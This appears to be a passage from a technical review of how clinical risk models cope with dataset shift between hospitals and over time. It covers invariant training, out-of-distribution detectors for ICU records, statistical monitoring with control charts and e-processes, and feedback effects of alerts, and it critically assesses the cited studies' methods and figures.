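Zhang and Li question whether pretraining makes models robust at all. A network that learns to reconstruct records has to represent local habits, because those habits help to determine which codes appear. Zhang and Li therefore add two penalties to ordinary training:

minimize L_outcome + γ · Σ ‖w_e − w_e′‖² − λ · L_hospital

L_outcome is the prediction loss. The vector w_e contains the best final weights for hospital e alone, so the second term penalizes features that would need different weights at different hospitals, much as IRM does. L_hospital is the loss of a second network trained to identify the hospital, and the minus sign rewards features that make that network fail.

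The experiments used records from four hospital systems to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and deterioration within 48 hours. All the models had the same encoder, with about 40 million parameters, and were trained on three of the systems and tested on the fourth. The last column shows how often a linear classifier correctly identified a patient's hospital system from the features.

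| Training | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, unseen hospital | ECE, unseen hospital | Hospital identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 | 72.1% |
| Masked pretraining, then outcomes | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.061 | 78.4% |
| Practice-invariant | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 | 39.7% |

The practice-invariant model gained 2.3 points over ordinary training at the unseen hospital and was better calibrated there, while masked pretraining gave no advantage. Each penalty also helped on its own. The AUROC was 0.831 without the adversarial term and 0.834 without the penalty on differing weights.

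This conflicts with the three clinical comparisons in which similar methods showed no consistent gain over ERM. One possible reason is that Zhang and Li held out only one hospital. Risk extrapolation gained three times as much on the Swiss data but failed everywhere else. In describing the experiment, Zhang and Li also don't name the hospitals, give the number of patients or explain how they chose γ and λ, and they report no confidence intervals for the results. If they tuned the penalties on the unseen hospital, the reported gain would be too optimistic.

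The adversarial term also doesn't quite match its stated purpose. Zhang and Li want the features to be independent of the hospital among patients with the same outcome, which would allow death rates to differ between hospitals. But the second network never receives the outcome, so the term pushes the features towards the same overall distribution at every hospital. This would worsen calibration if death rates were very different. Calibration improved, which suggests that the death rates were similar or that the alignment was far from complete.

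Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, report a similar gain with another invariance method, about 2.0 AUROC points on average. They trained on diabetic patients from one racial group and tested on three others, using records from 130 US hospitals and care facilities. The training data came from a single environment, with no real differences between environments to learn from, so the method generated synthetic patients and looked for relations that were the same in the real and synthetic records. Whether these relations hold in other groups depends on how well the synthetic patients imitate the differences between groups. All four groups came from the same hospital data set, so the experiment doesn't test a move to a new hospital.

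### Why the pretraining studies disagree

The most important difference between the Toronto experiment and Zhang and Li's is access to local outcomes. In Toronto, a logistic regression learned from local patients how the pretrained features relate to each outcome, whereas Zhang and Li allowed no outcomes from the unseen hospital. In the lactate example, a representation that includes both the decision to test and the result is useful at either hospital if each fits its own weights, but it predicts poorly at the routine hospital with weights from the selective one. Pretraining can therefore produce features that transfer well even when a finished model built on them does not.

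The earlier Stanford result needs another explanation, because that study also used no outcomes from the later years. The studies disagree partly because they tested different tasks. Guo and colleagues found that the pretrained model decayed more slowly on long stays and transfers to intensive care, neither of which Zhang and Li tested. On death and readmission, which both studies included, their results are closer than their conclusions suggest. At Stanford, the baseline's ranking for deaths did not clearly decay, so there was little decay for pretraining to prevent, and the pretrained model decayed more than the baseline on readmission.

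The choice of baseline explains less of the difference between the studies' results. The Stanford researchers' logistic regression on codes is easier to beat than the transformer network that Zhang and Li trained on outcomes alone. But the Stanford researchers also compared their pretrained model with a network of the same type without pretraining, and the pretrained model still ranked patients at least as well.

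Differences in the data are harder to assess. A later year at Stanford has the same record system, many of the same staff and some of the same patients, so features learned from earlier years may still fit. Another hospital can differ in all of these. The amount of labelled data could matter too. In Toronto and in the intensive care study, pretraining helped most when there were few outcomes to learn from. In Zhang and Li's experiment, masked pretraining was slightly worse than ordinary training even at the training hospitals. This suggests that labelled data were plentiful or that the pretraining was not very effective, and in either case there was little benefit to carry over to a new hospital.

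One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would start from one pretrained network, hold out each of perhaps ten hospitals in turn, and also set aside later years. They would train the final model with ERM and with the practice-invariant objective, and fix the rule for choosing the penalties before seeing any results. They would test every version twice at each held-out hospital, once with the final weights from the other hospitals and once with weights fitted to local outcomes. If the pretrained features failed only with the other hospitals' weights, the hospital would need local outcomes more than a new training objective.

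## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar patients

Since robust training rarely beats ERM on clinical records, a hospital might settle for a warning when a patient is unlike the training data. An OOD detector computes a novelty score f(x) for each patient and compares it with a threshold λ:

flag the patient if f(x) ≥ λ

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar patients but also raises more false alarms. To compare novelty scores without fixing a threshold, researchers again use the AUROC, which here means the chance that a random OOD patient has a higher novelty score than a random ID patient. This detection AUROC doesn't measure whether the model's predictions are right.

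### The main novelty scores

Let p be the predicted risk, x a patient's row of data, and μ and Σ the mean and covariance of the training data.

| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, reversed | 1 − max(p, 1 − p) | The predicted risk is near 50% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Standard deviation of p₁, …, p_K | K separately trained models give different risks |
| Mahalanobis distance | √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) | The values, or their combination, are unusual |
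| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖ | Even the k-th closest training patient is far away |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x − x̂‖² | An autoencoder restores the row badly |
| Density | −log p(x) | A model of the training data gives the row a low probability |

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations. Suppose systolic and diastolic blood pressure have a correlation of 0.8. A patient with both pressures two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. A patient whose systolic pressure is one standard deviation above average and whose diastolic pressure is one standard deviation below has a distance of 3.2, because the two pressures usually rise and fall together.

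An autoencoder is a network that compresses each row into a few numbers and is trained to reconstruct the row from them. It learns the patterns of the training patients, so it should make larger errors on a patient who doesn't follow them.

Confidence and disagreement scores come from the prediction model. Distance scores can use either the original columns or a prediction network's internal features. Post-hoc scores are those that developers can add to a finished prediction model.

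### Why a classifier grows more certain far from its data

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested scores for detecting unfamiliar patients on models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data came from MIMIC-III and eICU, with 14 variables summarized in 588 columns. In one test, they multiplied a randomly chosen column by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and repeated this for 100 columns. For most scores based on a classifier's uncertainty, the detection AUROC fell far below 0.5 as the factor grew, although larger changes should be easier to detect. The classifiers were therefore more certain about corrupted records than about real ones.

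A logistic model with one input shows why. Suppose it predicts death from lactate in millimoles per litre:

log-odds of death = −3 + 0.5 × lactate

Suppose the training patients have a mean lactate of 2 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 2 mmol/L. A laboratory then reports a lactate of 2 mmol/L in milligrams per decilitre, so the record contains 18. Suppose also that the ensemble has five models with the same intercept and slopes between 0.4 and 0.6.

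| Recorded lactate | Predicted risk | Confidence | Risks from the five models | Distance from the training mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 10–14% | 0 standard deviations |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 35–65% | 2 standard deviations |
| 18 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5–99.96% | 8 standard deviations |

Confidence is lowest at the decision boundary, where the risk is 50%, and rises with distance from it. The same happens with many inputs, because moving a record t steps from x in a direction v changes the log-odds by t(w·v), where w contains the model's weights. The magnitude of the log-odds therefore grows without limit unless w·v is exactly zero. Common neural networks are piecewise linear, so they usually behave the same way far from the data. An ensemble doesn't solve the problem, because its members disagree mainly near the boundary. Only the distance in the last column identifies the wrong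 unit.

An autoencoder, a simple density model and two classifiers detected the altered records. But one of the classifiers, a Bayesian network, had an AUROC of only 0.63 for predicting death in MIMIC-III, compared with about 0.85 for the other networks. Ulmer and colleagues think its uncertainty came from underfitting.

They also removed groups of patients from the training data and tested whether the scores could identify them as unfamiliar. The groups included women, elective admissions and patients with epilepsy or kidney failure. Apart from newborns, most groups went undetected, even by the autoencoder and the density model.

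### A larger comparison

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) compared seven density-based detectors, including autoencoders, with 17 post-hoc detectors. They applied the post-hoc detectors to three kinds of neural network trained to predict death in hospital. The experiments used data from 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV.

The table shows the detection AUROC in percent. Where a cell has two values, the first is from training on eICU and the second from training on MIMIC-IV. In the age test, the training patients were over 70 and the OOD patients were younger. In the ward test, the training patients had started in a cardiac ICU and the OOD patients in another unit.

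| Detector | Other database | Other age group | Other first ward (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 96.5 / 99.8 | 50.0 / 56.8 | 79.4 |
| Normalizing flow | 100.0 / 87.4 | 49.7 / 51.6 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance, residual network | 96.9 / 99.7 | 51.6 / 55.4 | 74.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, residual network | 91.2 / 93.0 | 50.1 / 54.3 | 57.7 |
| Softmax confidence, simple network | 51.2 / 13.4 | 46.3 / 52.4 | 66.0 |
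| Softmax confidence, transformer | 74.3 / 66.1 | 48.1 / 53.4 | 77.6 |

(A normalizing flow is a density model that transforms the data into a normal distribution.)

The simple network trained on MIMIC-IV usually made more confident predictions for eICU patients than for MIMIC-IV patients. The transformer did this less often. Distances computed from a network's features detected unfamiliar patients about as well as the autoencoder did, so a post-hoc detector can work well if it uses more than the predicted risk.

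No detector separated the age groups well. In eICU, an autoencoder set to flag 95% of the younger patients would also flag 94.3% of those over 70, which is hardly better than flagging everyone. A simple rule that compares a patient's age with 70 would separate these groups perfectly. If developers know whom they excluded from the training data, an explicit rule is the better safeguard, and they need a detector only for differences that nobody has listed.

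### Patients or database formatting?

An AUROC near 100% is suspicious because Boston's intensive-care patients have the same diseases as patients at other US hospitals, and their physiology must overlap considerably. Ulmer and colleagues plotted MIMIC-III and eICU patients in one space and found the two groups almost completely separate. But models trained on either database predicted deaths in the other well.

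One possible explanation is that a detector could recognize a database by how often it records heart rate. Azizmalayeri and colleagues prepared the two databases with different software, and their columns include the number of measurements in each time window. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) found that recording frequencies differed among three Dutch hospitals, probably because of local practice. They warned that autoencoders react to such differences, and they left measurement counts out of their model.

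The experiments can't show how much of the near-perfect detection comes from formatting, because no patient appears in both formats. A more informative test would hold out individual hospitals within eICU, where the record format varies less, and repeat the comparison without measurement counts.

Detecting a change of format is still useful, because a change like Boston's new bedside software in 2008 can make a model's predictions much worse. But such a change affects every patient, so the solution is to repair the data feed rather than issue a warning for each patient.

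### When failing to flag a patient is no fault

Ulmer and colleagues counted it as a failure when a model trained on one sex didn't flag patients of the other. Avati and colleagues disagree, because models in BEDS-Bench that were trained on one sex worked just as well on the other, and flagging all patients of the other sex would have meant discarding good predictions. Detection AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.51, as they should be if the models have no reason to be less confident about the other sex.

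A high detection AUROC can be equally misleading. A random forest trained on patients aged 15 to 50 had a detection AUROC of 0.782 for patients in their fifties and 0.778 for those over 80. Its ranking of patients by risk of death was as good as before for those in their fifties but much worse for those over 80, so the novelty score didn't distinguish the harmless change from the harmful one.

Part of the trouble is that the usual measures of confidence treat a predicted risk of 50% as the least confident, even when deaths are rare. If only 7% of patients die, a predicted risk of 40% is a strong warning, but it counts as less confident than a prediction of 5%. A detector based on confidence may therefore flag older patients simply because the model gives them higher risks.

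Failing to flag patients for whom a model predicts poorly is more dangerous than flagging patients for whom it predicts well. Ulmer and colleagues found that their scores hardly distinguished emergency admissions from the training patients, although the AUROC for predicting death among emergency admissions was only 0.71 to 0.74. Without a comparison model trained on emergency admissions, it isn't certain that unfamiliarity caused the poor predictions.

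Detection should be judged by the errors it prevents. Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 patients, and a detector refers 50 patients to a clinician, who misclassifies 10 of them. If the model was wrong about 20 of those 50, total errors fall to 80 + 10 = 90. If the detector flags patients at random, the model was wrong about only five of them, and total errors rise to 95 + 10 = 105. These totals don't depend on whether the 50 patients came from another hospital.

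### What happens when a model abstains

*Out-of-distribution Reject Option Method for Dataset Shift Problem* (Tosaki, Uchino and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to health checkups in Japan. The researchers trained models in the city of Hirosaki to predict who would develop a disease within a year, then tested them in Wakayama. A detector ranked the people in Wakayama by novelty, and the model made no prediction for the most unusual ones. The researchers plotted the AUROC of the remaining predictions against the share of people rejected. Random rejection would leave this AUROC unchanged on average, so a rise is evidence that the model ranked the people with high novelty scores badly.

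The best results came from a variational autoencoder, which represents each person as a probability distribution instead of a single set of compressed numbers. Rejecting 31.1% of people raised the AUROC for diabetes from 0.80 to 0.90, and rejecting 34% raised it for dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats) from 0.70 to 0.76. The same detector made little difference for hypertension, where the model's AUROC had dropped by only 0.02 in the move and ensemble disagreement worked better. Two scores developed for images didn't raise the AUROC for any of the diseases.

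These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Tosaki and colleagues report the peak of each curve, which they could find only by using outcomes from Wakayama. A hospital would have to choose the rejection rate in advance.

The improvement also requires leaving almost a third of people without a diabetes prediction. Among people who later developed diabetes, those rejected had lower HbA1c than those accepted. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over recent months, and the model relied on it heavily, so the rejected people may be the future patients it would have missed. Rejecting them raises the AUROC, but it helps them only if someone offers them another test.

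Dam and colleagues studied a model that hospitals already use to estimate the risk of readmission or death within seven days of leaving intensive care. They trained a version on two hospitals, tested it at a third, Amsterdam University Medical Center, and used an autoencoder to score each patient's novelty. Predictions got worse for patients above the 99th percentile of this score. But the model trained on Amsterdam's own patients declined about as much for this group as those trained elsewhere, which suggests that these patients are difficult for any model. The evidence is also thin, because one percent of Amsterdam's roughly 3,000 test patients would be 30 people, with about two readmissions or deaths at the average rate.

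Below that extreme, the imported models performed about equally at all levels of novelty, and novelty did not explain their largest errors. A model from OLVG, a teaching hospital that also performs heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 8.5% for Amsterdam's heart surgery patients, but only 2.2% had the outcome. Dam and colleagues point to differences in surgical technique and to strict local discharge rules. If such differences change p(y|x) but not p(x), a detector that uses only the inputs can't detect them. Lu and Ishwaran (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their own method in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*.

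### Distance on the variables that matter

Lu and Ishwaran address a different weakness. A patient can be unusual in ways that have no bearing on the prediction, and many irrelevant columns can hide a change in an important one. With 588 independent, standardized columns, a typical patient's squared distance from the mean is 588, with a standard deviation of about 34. A reading five standard deviations from the mean adds about 24, which is less than the ordinary variation between patients. If the detector used only the ten columns that matter for the prediction, the typical squared distance would be 10, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and the same reading would stand out clearly. (Real columns are correlated, which makes the contrast smaller.)

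Their method trains a random forest and finds the variables whose removal from its decision rules changes the predicted outcome. It then uses the forest to select comparable training cases and averages the patient's distance to them on those variables alone:

d(x) = (1/K) Σ D_S(x, z), summed over the K comparable cases z

Here S is the set of selected variables. In tests with numerical and survival outcomes, the method did particularly well when the researchers shifted a few important variables slightly or changed the correlations between variables. The method addresses the male-female objection, since a difference that doesn't affect the prediction shouldn't raise the score. But it depends on the training data, and a variable that was irrelevant at the first hospital may matter at the second.

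### Choosing a detector

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) give practical guidelines for comparing detectors on a hospital's own data. They advise against relying on a classifier's confidence and recommend density models, chosen to suit the number of columns and the share of categorical variables. They warn that if few training patients had the outcome, a detector may flag new patients who will have it. A mortality model that abstained on such patients would give no prediction for many of those at greatest risk.

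For test cases, they suggest three kinds of patients:

- People whom the developers excluded by a fixed criterion, such as age.
- People whose status can change, for example patients on a ventilator when the model is meant for those about to leave intensive care.
- People with a new disease, or one that the developers removed from the training data.

The guidelines also recommend that developers identify which variables produced the highest scores and show the highest-scoring cases to clinicians, who can judge whether the patients are unusual or the data are wrong. Speed matters if the hospital wants such explanations at the bedside, and the autoencoder and a simple density model were almost 30 times faster than the other detectors.

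Zadorozhny and colleagues applied the guidelines to a readmission model in Amsterdam. The model uses data from a patient's last day in intensive care, so patients further from discharge should get higher novelty scores, and with most detectors they did. A normalizing flow distinguished patients on blood pressure drugs from the training patients with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. For patients with COVID-19, the AUROC was above 0.90, but their records came from a separate data collection, so differences in formatting may have contributed to that result.

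In MIMIC-IV, a normalizing flow detected patients from other wards with an AUROC of 31.8%, compared with 79.4% for the autoencoder. The best detector at one hospital can therefore be worse than chance at another, which is a good reason to test detectors locally.

Detection thresholds also need to be tested locally. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied detectors for tabular foundation models, mostly on data from outside medicine. The detectors had to flag rows of an unknown class, but not ordinary rows from a new group, such as a new person. Detection AUROC fell by 5 to 16 points when the ordinary test rows came from new groups instead of familiar ones. In one data set, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar groups, 0.76 for the unknown class and only 0.51 for ordinary rows from new groups. Similarly, a detector with a threshold set at one hospital could flag far too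 many ordinary patients at another.

Wu and colleagues correct for this by leaving groups out of the labelled data given to the model and scoring them as if they were new. Developers with records from ten hospitals could do the same, scoring each hospital's patients with a detector fitted to the other nine and using those scores to set the threshold. Across 14 tables, this correction and a combination of several scores raised the average detection AUROC to 81.8%, compared with 74.4% for a tuned nearest-neighbour detector. But the method still had to flag about half of the ordinary rows to catch 95% of the unknown class.

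### The cost of a flag

Hospitals can respond to a flag by withholding the prediction, showing it with a warning, or asking a clinician to assess the patient without it. Dam and colleagues suggest that clinicians treat a flagged prediction with caution or disregard it. Withholding flagged predictions prevents staff from trusting wrong ones, but it also removes correct ones. A warning does little if staff have learned to ignore it.

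False alarms are a problem even for detectors with high AUROCs. The autoencoder trained on eICU had a false alarm rate of 17.5% when it caught 95% of the patients from the other database. If 10 of 1,000 patients were unfamiliar and the detector performed equally well on them, it would flag nine or ten of them and about 173 of the other 990, so only one flag in 19 would be correct. The autoencoder trained on MIMIC-IV had a rate of 0.2%, which would produce about two false alarms. Both rates come from the easy comparison between databases. At the false alarm rate from the age test in eICU, the detector would flag more than 930 ordinary patients.

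The acceptable number of flags depends on what staff do with them. A clinician who must reassess each flagged patient has time for only a few, but an automatic request to repeat an implausible blood test takes much less work.

### Irregular sequences

Most of these detectors use tables of summary statistics, which discard much of the order of events. A patient whose blood pressure falls and recovers can have nearly the same minimum, maximum and mean as one whose pressure recovers and then falls again. Summaries of the first and last hours preserve some of this order, but not the timing of each measurement and treatment.

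Ulmer and colleagues replaced missing values with the column's average. When a detector measures a patient's squared distance from the mean and treats columns as independent, each replaced value adds zero, whereas a measured value adds one on average. A patient with half the columns missing therefore appears more typical than a fully measured one, although the model has less information about that patient. Including measurement counts can reveal the gaps, but it also makes the detector sensitive to local measurement routines.

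Detectors that use the sequence directly have had limited success. In BEDS-Bench, the recurrent network had a detection AUROC of about 0.49 for each of the four older age groups, although it was much worse at predicting deaths among the oldest patients. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) found that most leading detectors also performed poorly on time series with several variables, and that methods based on a network's internal features were more promising. Their data weren't specifically clinical, so the results don't show how well these methods work on blood tests taken at irregular times.

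*Toward automated neonatal EEG analysis* (2026) describes software that checks each channel of a newborn's brain recording separately. It identifies unfamiliar channels by applying an isolation forest to nine features of the signal's frequencies. An isolation forest finds cases that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The software leaves those channels out and predicts from the others. If noise covers more than half of a segment, the software marks the segment as unreliable or excludes it.

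Health record software could treat a lactate of 18 as missing until someone confirms the unit. Researchers could test a detector for irregular sequences by delaying or deleting measurements to match another hospital's routine, then checking whether the novelty score rises most for the patients whose predictions get worse.

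## Monitoring a patient population for harmful change

Novelty scores apply to single patients. To monitor a population, hospital staff have to compare groups, such as a model's training patients and everyone admitted in the last two weeks, and work out whether a difference makes the model's predictions worse. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), clinicians often make only sporadic, manual checks of average performance, and an average can hide a decline in a subgroup.

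### Comparing old patients with new ones

A two-sample test estimates how often two groups would differ at least as much as they do if both came from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests on images. The simplest approach tests each column separately. For a numerical column, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. Testing 714 columns gives 714 chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of columns. This lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.00007, so the test can miss a moderate change in one column.

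Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows. It uses a similarity k between two patients, which is 1 if their rows are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

MMD² = average k among old patients + average k among new patients − 2 × average k between old and new

Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between cases. If two earlier patients have lactates of 1 and 2 mmol/L and two new ones have 3 and 4, the median distance is 1.5. The average similarity is then 0.51 within each group and 0.16 between them, so MMD² is about 0.70.

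A permutation test checks whether 0.70 is large by shuffling the labels "old" and "new" and repeating the calculation. Four patients can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The real split gives the highest value of the three, so the p-value is 1/3, which is no evidence of change. With five patients in each group, there are 126 possible splits, so the p-value can fall below 0.01.

Another method trains a classifier on half of the data to tell old patients from new ones, then tests it on the other half. If the population hasn't changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. An accuracy of 53% or more would occur by chance in about 3% of tests with 1,000 held-out patients, but in 22% of tests with 200.

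The classifier also shows which patients look most typical of the new period. Rabanser and colleagues suggest getting the true labels for those patients first and checking the prediction model on them, as a rough test of harm. But a classifier can also tell the periods apart using a detail that the prediction model ignores, such as a new item number for a measurement that isn't one of the model's inputs.

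### Testing the model's own predictions

A test on the predicted risks leaves out most such details. In the earlier example of a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, the share of flagged patients falls from 21.5% to 16.3% when mortality falls from 10% to 2%. Under label shift, any change in prevalence changes this share, unless the model flags patients who die and patients who survive equally often. A drop from 21.5% to 16.3% is more than four standard errors with 1,000 new patients, but less than one and a half with 100.

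Rabanser and colleagues found in their experiments that testing a classifier's outputs detected shifts best overall, even when the shift was not a label shift. But their classifiers had ten classes, whereas a mortality model outputs only one number, so opposite changes in the inputs can more easily cancel out. Like every test on unlabelled records, this one can't detect a shift that changes only p(y|x).

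### Charting errors once outcomes arrive

When outcomes are known, a hospital can track the errors themselves. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts, which engineers developed for manufacturing. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance. If at least 30% of a model's alerts should be right, the chart can be

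C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + 0.30 − y_t)

Here y_t is 1 if the t-th flagged patient deteriorates and 0 otherwise. A false alert raises the chart by 0.30 and a correct one lowers it by 0.70, so the chart does not drift upward as long as at least 30% of alerts are correct. An alarm limit of about 28 keeps the chance of a false alarm near 10% over 1,000 flagged patients. If the share of correct alerts drops to 20%, the chart rises by an average of 0.10 per flagged patient and reaches the limit after about 280 patients. If the share drops to 10%, it reaches the limit after about 140.

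The hospital charts calibration by adding up predicted risk minus outcome over all patients, and uses a second chart for errors in the opposite direction. The AUROC cannot be calculated for a single patient, so staff compute it for batches of patients.

Feng and colleagues warn that such measures can worsen when p(x) changes, as well as when p(y|x) does. To isolate changes in p(y|x), they suggest charts that compare the original model with one refitted to recent patients. Outcomes can arrive late, so for a model that predicts 30-day survival, they propose also charting how well it predicts five-day survival, as an early warning.

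### Windows, repeated tests and seasons

A short window reacts quickly but contains few patients. Three days after a sudden change, patients admitted since the change make up 21% of a 14-day window and 5% of a 60-day window.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. When nothing has changed, a daily test with a threshold of p < 0.05 gives about 18 a year, and a threshold of 0.01 gives almost four. These false alarms tend to come in runs because consecutive 14-day windows share 13 days of patients.

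The CUSUM limit above allows for repeated looks only over a period fixed in advance, while an e-process allows for them over any period. The e-process measures evidence against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Its value starts at 1 and can't grow on average while that hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance that the value ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Return-to-Baseline Testing via Empirically Calibrated e-processes* (2026) relies on this inequality for continuous monitoring.

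For the alerts, one could multiply the value by 0.20/0.30 whenever a flagged patient deteriorates and by 0.80/0.70 whenever one doesn't. The average multiplier is 1 if 30% of alerts are right. If only 20% are right from the start, the value typically reaches 20 after about 120 flagged patients. If the share falls to 20% only after a long period of good performance, the value will have shrunk almost to zero and would take far longer to reach 20. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring credit models, therefore uses versions of this method that restart.

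Seasonal changes cause alarms that are correct but useless. A hospital that compares January's patients with a whole year's may get an alarm every winter, when respiratory infections are common. It could compare them with patients from earlier Januaries instead, though those patients may differ in other ways. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the value expected for the season and charting the difference between the observed value and the prediction.

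### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues tested monitoring on records of 143,049 patients in the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals, from 2010 to August 2020. Every 24 hours, a recurrent network used 91 variables to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They first tried several detectors on artificial shifts, such as added noise. The best one applied MMD to the network's predicted risks, and they then used it on real differences between patients.

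| Difference between the groups | Shift detected? |
|---|---|
| Sex | No |
| Age under 65 | Yes, and larger for younger groups |
| Arrival from a nursing home or an acute care institution | Yes |
| Academic hospitals → community hospitals | No |
| Community hospitals → academic hospitals | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test, two hospitals | No |
| Fewer BNP or D-dimer tests, one hospital | Yes |
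| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| April 2020, in a 14-day window | Yes |

(Troponin indicates heart damage, BNP heart failure and D-dimer blood clotting.)

The pandemic shift lasted about a month, and the longer comparison window hid it. The troponin result shows that a laboratory can replace an assay without detectably changing predicted risks.

A detected shift did not always mean worse predictions. When the researchers moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over but rose by 0.07 for younger ones. The largest losses were in subgroups. After the change in BNP testing, the AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26. The paper's standard errors come from five training runs with different starting weights, so they don't account for the small number of patients in some subgroups.

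Subasri and colleagues then simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating the model when the detector found a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The best settings included a threshold of p < 0.01, 1,000 encounters per test and retraining on the previous 60 days of data. The researchers seem to have chosen these settings using the same 18 months of data, which would make the results too optimistic.

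The size of the gain is also unclear. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44, which would require the unchanged model's AUROC to have fallen to 0.56 or lower. Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups reported, so 0.44 is probably a misprint.

A single hospital would have trouble copying these settings. The seven hospitals together contributed about 37 patients a day, or about five each, and at that rate one hospital would need several months to collect 1,000 patients.

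### Estimating errors before outcomes are known

A detector can show that patients have changed but not how many errors the model now makes. One way to estimate this is to reweight older patients whose outcomes are known, so that they resemble the new ones. The same method works for a new hospital. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend it to outcomes that are known only for some patients, for example because they depend on a test that doctors don't always order:

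estimated error = average over source patients of [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × [D / π(x)] × error

D is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the probability that the outcome is known for a patient with inputs x. Suppose a hospital has 800 patients under 70 and 200 who are 70 or over, and at a new hospital half of the patients are 70 or over.

| | Under 70 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|
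| Patients at the first hospital | 800 | 200 |
| Outcome known | 400 | 50 |
| Errors among these | 20 (5%) | 10 (20%) |
| Weight for the new mix of ages | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Weight for missing outcomes | 2 | 4 |
| Combined weight | 1.25 | 10 |

The unweighted error rate is 30 in 450, or 6.7%. The weighted rate is (20 × 1.25 + 10 × 10) / 1,000 = 12.5%, which is correct for the new hospital if the error rates by age are the same there. But each older patient with a known outcome counts ten times, so one more error among those 50 would raise the estimate by one percentage point.

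To reduce this instability, Ulichney and Coston also train a model to predict the error from the inputs. They average its predictions over the new patients and use the weighted cases only to correct its mistakes. If this model predicted an error of 5% for younger patients and 16% for older ones, the average would be 10.5%, and the correction for the older half would add 2 points.

They tested the method on eICU by training models at hospital 208, whose patients are close to the database's average in age and ethnicity, and estimating the models' errors at three other hospitals. Hospital 443 has younger patients and more African Americans, hospital 199 has more white patients, and hospital 283 has older patients and more of unknown or other ethnicity. In one experiment they kept the real inputs but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. Their method had the least bias at all three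 hospitals, while methods that corrected only for the patient mix or only for missing outcomes could be substantially biased.

A second experiment used real results from four laboratory tests, including BNP, which were known only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. For BNP at hospitals 443 and 199, the error measured at hospital 208 was significantly lower than the new method's estimate. Results for untested patients are unknown, so this experiment shows that the methods give different estimates but not which one is right.

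The estimate rests on four assumptions:

- **The relation p(y|x) is the same in both places.** This fails if one hospital treats patients earlier.
- **Recorded inputs explain whose outcome is known.** This fails if doctors order a test because a patient looks breathless and no column records it.
- **Every kind of patient has some chance of a known outcome.** This fails if doctors never order the test for some group.
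- **Every kind of new patient also occurs among the old ones.** This fails for children if all the old patients are adults.

In simulations, the method performed fairly well when the last two assumptions did not fully hold. When either of the first two failed, every method became more biased as the violation grew. The available data cannot be used to check either of these first two assumptions, and both are doubtful in the laboratory test experiment, where the inputs were only demographics, admission details and unit type, while the doctors could also see patients' symptoms.

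### When alerts change the outcomes

Even complete outcome data can mislead once staff act on a model's alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of those 100 would deteriorate without early treatment. Treatment prompted by the alerts prevents 15 of these cases. Another 20 patients deteriorate without being flagged.

| | Without the extra treatment | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
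| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of alerts that look right (PPV) | 30% | 15% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| AUROC of the alert | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The model identifies the same patients as before, and 15 people are better off. Yet the CUSUM chart described above would rise by 0.15 per flagged patient and signal an alarm after about 190 flagged patients. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the most effective interventions can make a model look the least accurate.

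Feedback can also make a harmful model look good. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies an artificial lung to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A transplant patient whose predicted chance is 9% is refused the treatment and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them well after deployment, so a steady control chart does not prove that a model is safe.

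### Recovering what would have happened

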